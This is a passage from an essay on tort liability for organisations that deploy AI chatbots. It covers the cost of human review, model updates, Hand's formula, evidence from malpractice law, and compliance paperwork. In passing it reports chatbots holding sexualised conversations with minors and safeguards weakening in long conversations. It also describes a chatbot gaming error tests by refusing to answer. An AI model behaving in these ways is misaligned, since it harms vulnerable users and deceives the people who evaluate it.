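Real reviewers can consult the rules if they have time. Caseworkers who saw suggestions spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, which would cost about 41 cents at $40 an hour. The nonprofit's budget of $5 an answer would pay for seven and a half minutes at that rate. A lawyer who hears that a person approved every answer should therefore ask how long each review took and what the reviewer checked the answer against.

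*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad AI advice if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's. This makes review more expensive, because the reviewer has to answer every question herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems can "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Awareness may not be enough, because a reviewer can know about the tendency and still be unable to recognize a wrong answer.

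### Monitoring and incident response

Reviewing overall performance is cheaper than checking each answer, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an overall review reveals harm to individuals late. Automated grading could find some errors sooner. Vals AI found that its grading model agreed with SNAP experts 80.6% of the time. The model caught 33 of 40 failures and wrongly failed 15 of the 82 points that the experts had passed.

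If a grader with the same error rates screened the nonprofit's 20,000 answers before users saw them, it would flag about 495 of the 600 wrong answers and about 3,550 correct ones. Staff could check all the flagged answers for about $20,000. If they fixed 95% of the wrong ones, they would prevent about $37,600 of harm, so human review would now be worth its cost.

This estimate is optimistic because Vals AI's grader had an expert's checklist for each question, which a grader of live conversations would lack. Still, it shows that more than one combination of precautions can be reasonable. The screening would leave only about $10,400 of expected loss, so a court should not then fault the nonprofit for failing to spend $30,000 on approved text.

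Monitoring should also cover whether staff keep using the safeguards, because a checking tool offers little protection if they gradually stop opening it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers that included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline.

Incident response requires the nonprofit to correct an answer once it knows the answer is wrong, find the people who received it and reach them before they miss a deadline. There is little evidence on how much harm this prevents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "persistent gaps in measurement" across responsible AI generally. But the benefit can be large. If an outdated passage costs five people a week $800 each, correcting it after two weeks instead of twelve saves $40,000. Reaching the people who were misled is harder if the chatbot's users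 are anonymous, so the nonprofit could offer to take contact details from anyone who asks about eligibility.

### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors now change their models so often that a deployer's test results can quickly go out of date. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That September, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days.

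A newer model can be worse at a particular job. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.9% on Vals AI's benefits test, but the later Opus 5.5 scored 70.6%. In November Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about software code, because it was more likely to omit key facts. An omitted exception could mislead a benefits applicant as badly as a false statement.

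No reported decision appears to settle what a deployer must do when its vendor updates a model. Under Hand's formula, a retest would usually be easy to justify. Grading 500 answers at $5 each would cost the nonprofit $2,500. An update that doubled the error rate to 6% would add $48,000 of harm if nobody noticed for a year, so the retest would be worthwhile if the chance of such an update exceeded about 5%.

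Retesting every week would cost $130,000 a year, far more than the harm at stake. If the vendor allows it, the nonprofit should stay on a fixed version and test a new one before switching. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the nonprofit could regularly run a small set of questions with known answers and order a full test when the results shift. A deployer that does neither could hardly claim that a change in the model surprised it, since the vendor's frequent releases are public knowledge.

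### What a deployer can measure

The formula makes the decision look more exact than it is, because the nonprofit can measure only some of the inputs.

| Input | In the example | How the nonprofit could know |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about eligibility | 20,000 a year | Its logs give a close count |
| Wrong answers | 3% | Experts can grade a sample, with a margin of error |
| Misled users who act on the error | 10% | Mostly a guess, though follow-up surveys could narrow it |
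| Loss per person | $800 | Benefit rates are public, but hardship is hard to price |
| Cost of the precaution | $30,000 | Suppliers can quote a price, but not the cost to users of delays or missing answers |
| Share of the loss prevented | 80% | A guess until the nonprofit compares results with and without the precaution |

Even the error rate is uncertain. If experts graded 500 answers and found 15 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 5%. At 2% the approved text would prevent $25,600 of harm, less than it costs, while at 5% it would prevent $64,000. The share of users who act on an error matters just as much. If that share were 5% instead of 10%, with the error rate at 3%, the text would prevent only $19,200.

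In a case this close, the plaintiff may lose because she has to prove that the nonprofit was careless. Her case is stronger if the nonprofit never collected evidence that was easy to get. The guesses matter much less when a wrong answer can cause serious injury. At $200,000 per loss, the approved text would be worth its cost even if only one in a thousand misled users acted on the error.

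## Does liability reduce risk or reward paperwork?

Courts can use Learned Hand's formula to decide which precautions a deployer should have taken, but it does not show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes deployers take them. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s. In their models, liability can reduce accidents, but it also leads companies to favor the kinds of care a court can see.

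### The scale of an activity

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. Each time a company engages in an activity, it spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care, which economists write as x\*, is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)h

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays both, so it chooses x\*. Under negligence, if courts set the standard at x\*, the company chooses it too. Spending less would make it liable for the harm, and spending more would gain it nothing.

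Negligence and strict liability have different effects when the company also decides how much to use the chatbot. Suppose reasonable precautions cost the pharmacy 10 cents per conversation and leave customers with 40 cents of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful pharmacy does not pay for that harm, so it will use the chatbot for any conversation that saves it more than 10 cents. But society gains only when a conversation saves more than 50 cents. A million conversations that each save 30 cents would earn the pharmacy $200,000 after precautions and cost its customers $400,000. Under strict liability, the pharmacy would have to pay the $400,000, so it would stop using the chatbot for those conversations.

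Courts can reduce this problem by treating some decisions about scale as decisions about care. For example, a judge might ask whether the pharmacy should have kept its chatbot from answering drug questions. But Shavell suggests that courts would struggle to decide how much of an activity is too much, which may be why negligence law seldom covers how much of an activity someone does.

Strict liability, however, gives customers less reason to limit how often they rely on the chatbot, because they know the company will compensate them as long as they use it carefully each time. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on how careful each side is can lead both sides to the right level of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity matters more. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend when the victims are strangers, like Hugging Face's customers, who could do little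 to reduce their exposure to OpenAI's experiments.

### When the standard is uncertain

No deployer knows what care a jury will consider reasonable for a chatbot, although the simple model assumes that everyone knows what the law requires. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that this uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little.

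Two effects pull in opposite directions. A company that may escape liability anyway gains less from reducing harm, because it might never have paid for that harm. But extra care also improves its chance of escaping liability altogether, and this gain belongs to the company alone. If F is the chance of being held liable and L is the expected harm, a company at the socially best level of care will want to take still more care when

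(fall in F) × L > (1 − F) × (fall in L)

where each fall is the result of a little more care. The table gives an illustration with three levels of spending. In the fourth column the chance of liability drops steeply as care increases, from 95% to 50% to 10%. In the last column it barely changes, from 30% to 25% to 20%, perhaps because few victims sue or because juries cannot tell good safeguards from bad ones.

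| Spending on care | Harm that remains | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost, steep drop | Company's expected cost, slight drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $575,000 | $250,000 |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 | $275,000 |
| $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 | $325,000 | $350,000 |

Spending $200,000 is best for society, but the company spends $300,000 when the drop is steep and $100,000 when it is slight. Calfee and Craswell find that excessive care can be likely even if courts err equally often in both directions. They also show that multiplying damages, the usual remedy when some offenders escape, can make matters worse if companies are already too cautious.

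In their model, whatever lowers the chance of liability also lowers the harm. A certificate might lower only the chance of liability. Suppose it costs $20,000 and cuts the pharmacy's chance of paying for $300,000 of harm from 50% to 40%. The certificate saves the pharmacy $30,000 in expected damages but prevents no injuries, so a pharmacy that wants to save money will buy it.

### Care that a court can see

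A court can only require precautions it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Nobody can establish this after a crash, so negligence law gives drivers too little reason to check. Under strict liability, a driver pays for every crash and so has a reason to check the mirror even though a court can't verify it.

Much of the work that makes a chatbot safer is hard for a jury to judge. An engineer at a pharmacy may spend an afternoon reading conversations, notice that customers confuse two drug names, and change how the software searches its documents. A jury would need an expert to explain whether the engineer did this well, but it can easily see that the pharmacy has an AI policy. A lawyer preparing the pharmacy for a possible lawsuit will naturally start with the policy.

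Software leaves more evidence than driving does. Engineers keep dated records of changes to their code, and a tester can often put the same questions to the old and new versions. The harder problem is the cost of evaluating that evidence. A plaintiff with a $5,000 loss will not hire an expert to do it, although the family of someone who died might.

### How courts come to accept symbols

By 2003, many areas of American law, including employment and securities law, reduced or removed a company's liability if it had an "effective" internal compliance program. That year, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that such programs prevented misconduct. She argued that a program's outward features are easy to copy, and that courts have difficulty judging afterward whether it really worked.

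This can do harm in two ways. A company that profits from misconduct can adopt a convincing program and continue the misconduct. An honest company has to buy the same program, even if it already takes good care, because courts treat companies without one harshly. Krawiec noted that lawyers and compliance consultants also have a stake in how courts interpret vague rules. She did not claim that such programs are useless, and accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

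The sociologist Lauren Edelman proposed an explanation for why judges accept this. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination without saying how an employer should avoid it. Employers responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations, which spread until they looked like normal good management. Lawyers told clients that these structures would protect them and then made the same argument to judges, who came to treat the structures as signs of compliance. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what it means. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that judges deferred to such structures more often as the structures became more common.

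Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined how this affected the results of cases, using a random sample of 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of workplace structure. A judge "deferred" to a structure by treating it as evidence of nondiscrimination without seriously asking whether it worked. On average, an opinion deferred to 0.40 structures and scrutinized 0.42, so judges skipped the question about half the time.

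In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The court acknowledged these features but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, even though they otherwise tended to favor employees. Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case and many other factors, but they could not fully control for the strength of the evidence. Some employees may have lost because their cases were weak, and deference may only have been the easiest way for judges to explain the result.

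Negligence cases offer some protection against rewarding paperwork. An injured customer can compare a specific precaution with the company's policy and ask the jury which would have helped her, and courts have almost never treated compliance with an industry standard as conclusive proof of reasonable care. The danger is greater when a judge decides a case without a trial and the plaintiff has no expert. *Walters* came close to this, since nobody rebutted the testimony that OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading".

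### Hospital errors after damage caps

No study appears to have measured whether liability makes language models safer. The best evidence comes from medicine, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Researchers can therefore compare how care changed in states that revised their laws and in states that did not.

Many states have capped noneconomic damages, the part of an award that compensates for pain and suffering. If the fear of lawsuits makes hospitals careful, a cap should make them less careful. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that caps were associated with more preventable hospital injuries in five states that adopted them between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas). Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early draft for Jotwell, reports that the draft compared these states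 with 26 others and found a rise of 10% to 15% across a broad range of avoidable injuries.

Non-fatal harm increased, but deaths did not noticeably rise. The data came from hospital billing records, which miss some injuries, and Zabinski and Black conceded in the draft that another change in health care could have caused the decline in safety. The results were consistent across five states, which makes a coincidence less likely, but all five acted within three years.

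*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) covered a longer period, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005. It found that damage caps had almost no effect, and its main estimates ruled out increases in bad outcomes of more than about 4% to 7%. The two studies measured different things, and Engstrom also notes that Zabinski and Black saw safety decline gradually, whereas earlier research tended to look at the period right after a cap.

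### Changing the standard instead of the damages

Frakes and Jena thought caps on damages had a weak effect because malpractice law mostly requires doctors to do what other doctors do. A cap makes it cheaper to fall short of that standard, but the standard requires little that doctors would not have done anyway.

They tested this with another reform. Many states used to judge doctors by local customs, and roughly 14 of them switched to a national standard during the study. Doctors then had to meet a higher standard in places where care had been worse than the national average. The table gives the estimated changes in bad outcomes after each reform, controlling for other differences between the states.

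| Outcome | After a damage cap | After a national standard, in states with worse care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | −3.8% | −9.0% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −1.0% | −22.3% |
| Avoidable admissions that leave doctors little discretion | −1.7% | −27.2% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | 0.0% | −28.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | +4.2% | −42.0% |

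Nearly all of the estimated effects of the national standard were statistically significant, but none of the effects of caps was. In states where care had been better than average, the new standard arguably allowed doctors to do less, but care did not clearly get worse.

A state with unusually bad results might have improved without any change in the law. Frakes and Jena looked for signs that these states were already catching up before they adopted the national standard, and found none. The evidence still rests on a small number of states. Doctors may also have improved because the new rule told them what good care was, not because they feared lawsuits.

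The Hangzhou court asked a general-purpose service to use the technical measures common in its industry. Such a standard gives companies little reason to do better than they already do, however large the damages. But if a court ruled that a pharmacy's chatbot must pass questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist, every pharmacy would know what to change, even if the damages were small.

### Doctors whom patients cannot sue

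Liability can also make doctors do things that help nobody. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but family members treated there can, and anyone can sue a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, along with closures of base hospitals that forced patients to go elsewhere, to study the effects of immunity. They found suggestive evidence that it reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains that such comparisons are hard because few places treat similar patients both with and without the right to sue.

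If the extra 5% really brought no benefit, it is the medical equivalent of unnecessary paperwork. But active-duty patients are mostly young and fit, so a small decline in the quality of their care might not noticeably affect their health. Military doctors also answer to superiors who can discipline them. The study is therefore better evidence of the cost of caution than of what would happen if nobody held doctors to account.

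Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms. Most studies found no effect on the quality of care, and Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that damage caps generally reduce the use of health care without making patients worse off. They also warn that a study may find no effect only because it was too imprecise to detect one. A hospital association funded the work, although the views are the authors' own.

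Malpractice law may be an especially weak test of deterrence. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, most doctors carry insurance, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on her own record. A small pharmacy with ordinary insurance is in a similar position. OpenAI faces dozens of claims in its own name and under intense publicity, so each lawsuit probably affects it more than it would a doctor.

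### Safe harbors and clinical guidelines

In *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians*, Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 old malpractice claims from Oregon to see how a safe harbor for doctors who followed clinical guidelines would have affected them. It would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only about 1% of the claims.

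The study was a simulation, so it could not measure how doctors would have behaved if they had known about the protection. As its title suggests, the greater benefit might come from doctors following the guidelines more often and injuring fewer patients. That benefit depends on guidelines that specify the care a particular patient should receive. A safe harbor for following the NIST framework would reward a company for having a process to decide what to do, which is much less directly connected to preventing injury.

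### The surgical checklist

The same document can work well in one place and have no measurable effect in another. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams confirmed items aloud, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 patients afterward, and the rate of in-hospital complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

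Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced the checklist. The adjusted death rate within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation.

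Neither study settles whether checklists work. The study of eight hospitals had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, and its results are compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to 20%. The eight hospitals had also volunteered and trained their teams, while many in Ontario were responding to a reporting rule. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed there because surgical teams were not really using it.

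A pharmacy that required a pharmacist to tick a box beside each chatbot answer could repeat Ontario's experience. The caseworkers who accepted most of a chatbot's wrong suggestions would presumably have ticked such a box for those suggestions too, so a tick may not mean that the answer is right.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried a documentation rule for AI. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent audit for racial and sex bias within the year before using the tool, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates.

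Local Law 144 does not limit how biased the tool may be. Suppose it selects 40% of men and 20% of women. The audit would show that women were selected at half the rate of men, and the employer would comply by publishing that number. The employer could still be sued under ordinary discrimination law, so an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part in a decision for the law to apply, and an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

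The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also placed test calls to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had received two complaints in two years.

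The law failed partly because of weak enforcement, which more inspectors could fix. But even perfect enforcement would have produced little more than well-maintained web pages unless somebody used the published numbers to challenge a tool. To do that, an applicant needs to know that the tool rejected her and that its results are poor.

### Have lawsuits changed chatbots?

Chatbot companies have added safeguards soon after being sued. Character Technologies announced new protections around the time Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, including a pop-up directing some users to a suicide crisis line. A year later, it said it would stop letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The same day, the company publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it launched parental controls about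 a month later.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced at least when the companies acted. If a company publishes a detailed account of its weaknesses on the day of a lawsuit, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the suits were only one source of pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California enacted SB 243 in October. Character Technologies cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced its restrictions on minors.

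Companies also made some changes before the lawsuits or without them. OpenAI introduced break reminders weeks before the Raines sued. Meta announced new parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, after Reuters reported that its internal rules had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after the false police tip, although nobody appears to have sued over it.

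It is even harder to tell whether the new safeguards reduced harm. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This is better evidence than a policy announcement because it concerns what the model does. But OpenAI designed and graded the test, and better responses in a test may not prevent deaths.

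A proper study would give the same conversations to chatbots from companies that were sued and companies that were not, before and after the lawsuits. It might still underestimate the effect, since a lawsuit against OpenAI may also lead its competitors to make their chatbots safer.

### Why documents still matter

Courts should still consider documents. A customer harmed by a chatbot has no other way to learn which version she used, what tests it had passed or who knew about its errors. Requiring companies to keep records helps courts judge negligence by revealing some care that would otherwise stay hidden. It also reduces the uncertainty that leads companies to take too much or too little care, because a careful company can prove what it did.

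A document is stronger evidence of reasonable care if it could have come out badly for the company. A report that experts graded 500 of a pharmacy chatbot's answers and found 15 wrong can be checked against the answers, and the count would have been higher if the chatbot were worse. A policy stating that the pharmacy is committed to safe AI would read the same whatever the chatbot told customers. Meeting minutes fall in between, and they are stronger evidence if they record that somebody raised a problem and what the company decided to do about it.

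By this measure, an employer needs better evidence to meet Colorado's criteria for human review than to get a certificate. It has to show that reviewers had the authority and information to overrule the system, and anyone with the employer's records could count how often they did.

### Rewarding results

The most direct reform would protect a deployer only if its system performed well. Research on employment discrimination offers some support for this. According to a study that Krieger and colleagues cite, diversity training and similar programs did little for women and minorities, but hiring and promotion goals that the government held companies to increased the number of women and minority managers.

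Performance is hard to measure when the errors that matter are rare. To be 95% confident that a chatbot gives dangerous answers less than once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about 30,000 answers with no dangerous ones. At the $5 per answer assumed for the benefits chatbot, that would cost $150,000, which a large pharmacy chain could afford but the nonprofit could not. Small deployers would need to share tests or rely on their vendor's, and then check a smaller sample of their own questions.

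Companies would also adapt to whatever the test measured. A pharmacy could meet almost any limit on errors by having its chatbot refuse to answer. A fair test would count unnecessary refusals as well as wrong answers, and use questions the company had not seen.

Independent testing makes such tricks harder. In New York, the state comptroller's reviewers examined the same 32 companies as the first reviewers, and their findings show how much a second review can reveal. But an auditor is less independent when the company chooses and pays it, as California's SB 813 allows. Assigning auditors at random would help. Publishing the results would also help, because an auditor that passed a dangerous chatbot would then risk its own reputation.

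Incident reporting is useful because tests before launch will still miss problems that appear only in use. Reports from many deployers could reveal that a model update had made answers about drugs worse before any one pharmacy noticed. But a report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Engstrom notes that many experts believe malpractice liability discourages doctors from disclosing errors. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself while letting them prove the underlying facts with other evidence. They could also penalize companies that conceal serious incidents.

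A rebuttable presumption would be the most sensible way to give any of this legal effect, because an immunity would protect a pharmacy even if its chatbot had changed completely since it was tested. Customers can rebut the presumption only if they can see the evidence, so a deployer that claims it should have to disclose its full test results and incident records. A court could deny the presumption to a company that offers only policies and certificates.

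### What strict liability would and would not fix

In theory, strict liability would make most of these arrangements unnecessary. A company that pays for every injury gains nothing from a certificate that prevents none, and it has good reason to fund engineering that does prevent injuries, even if a jury couldn't understand it. It would also think harder about how widely to use a risky system. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to limit strict liability in this way. If courts accepted that argument, the growing popularity of AI agents would no longer be a reason to exempt the companies that use them.

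The theory assumes that the company receives the full benefit of its activity. The nonprofit earns nothing from the 19,400 people a year who get correct answers about their benefits from its chatbot. If it had to pay for every wrong answer, it might close the service, even though the correct answers were worth far more than the errors cost. A pharmacy that charges nothing for advice would face a milder version of the same problem. Strict liability fits better where a company keeps most of the gain and strangers bear the risk, as with tests of hacking agents.

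Liability also works only if victims sue and defendants can pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists these among four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety regulation. The other two are who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own systems better than a regulator does, which favors liability. But a startup whose agent shuts down a hospital may have no money left to compensate anyone, and thousands of people who each lose $50 to a bad answer will mostly not sue. A regulator can require the startup to test its agent before launch, and can fine the company responsible for the bad answer.

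Even under strict liability, Adam Raine's parents would have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death. The conversation logs would matter more to that proof than any policy, so a strict liability rule would also have to require companies to keep the logs.
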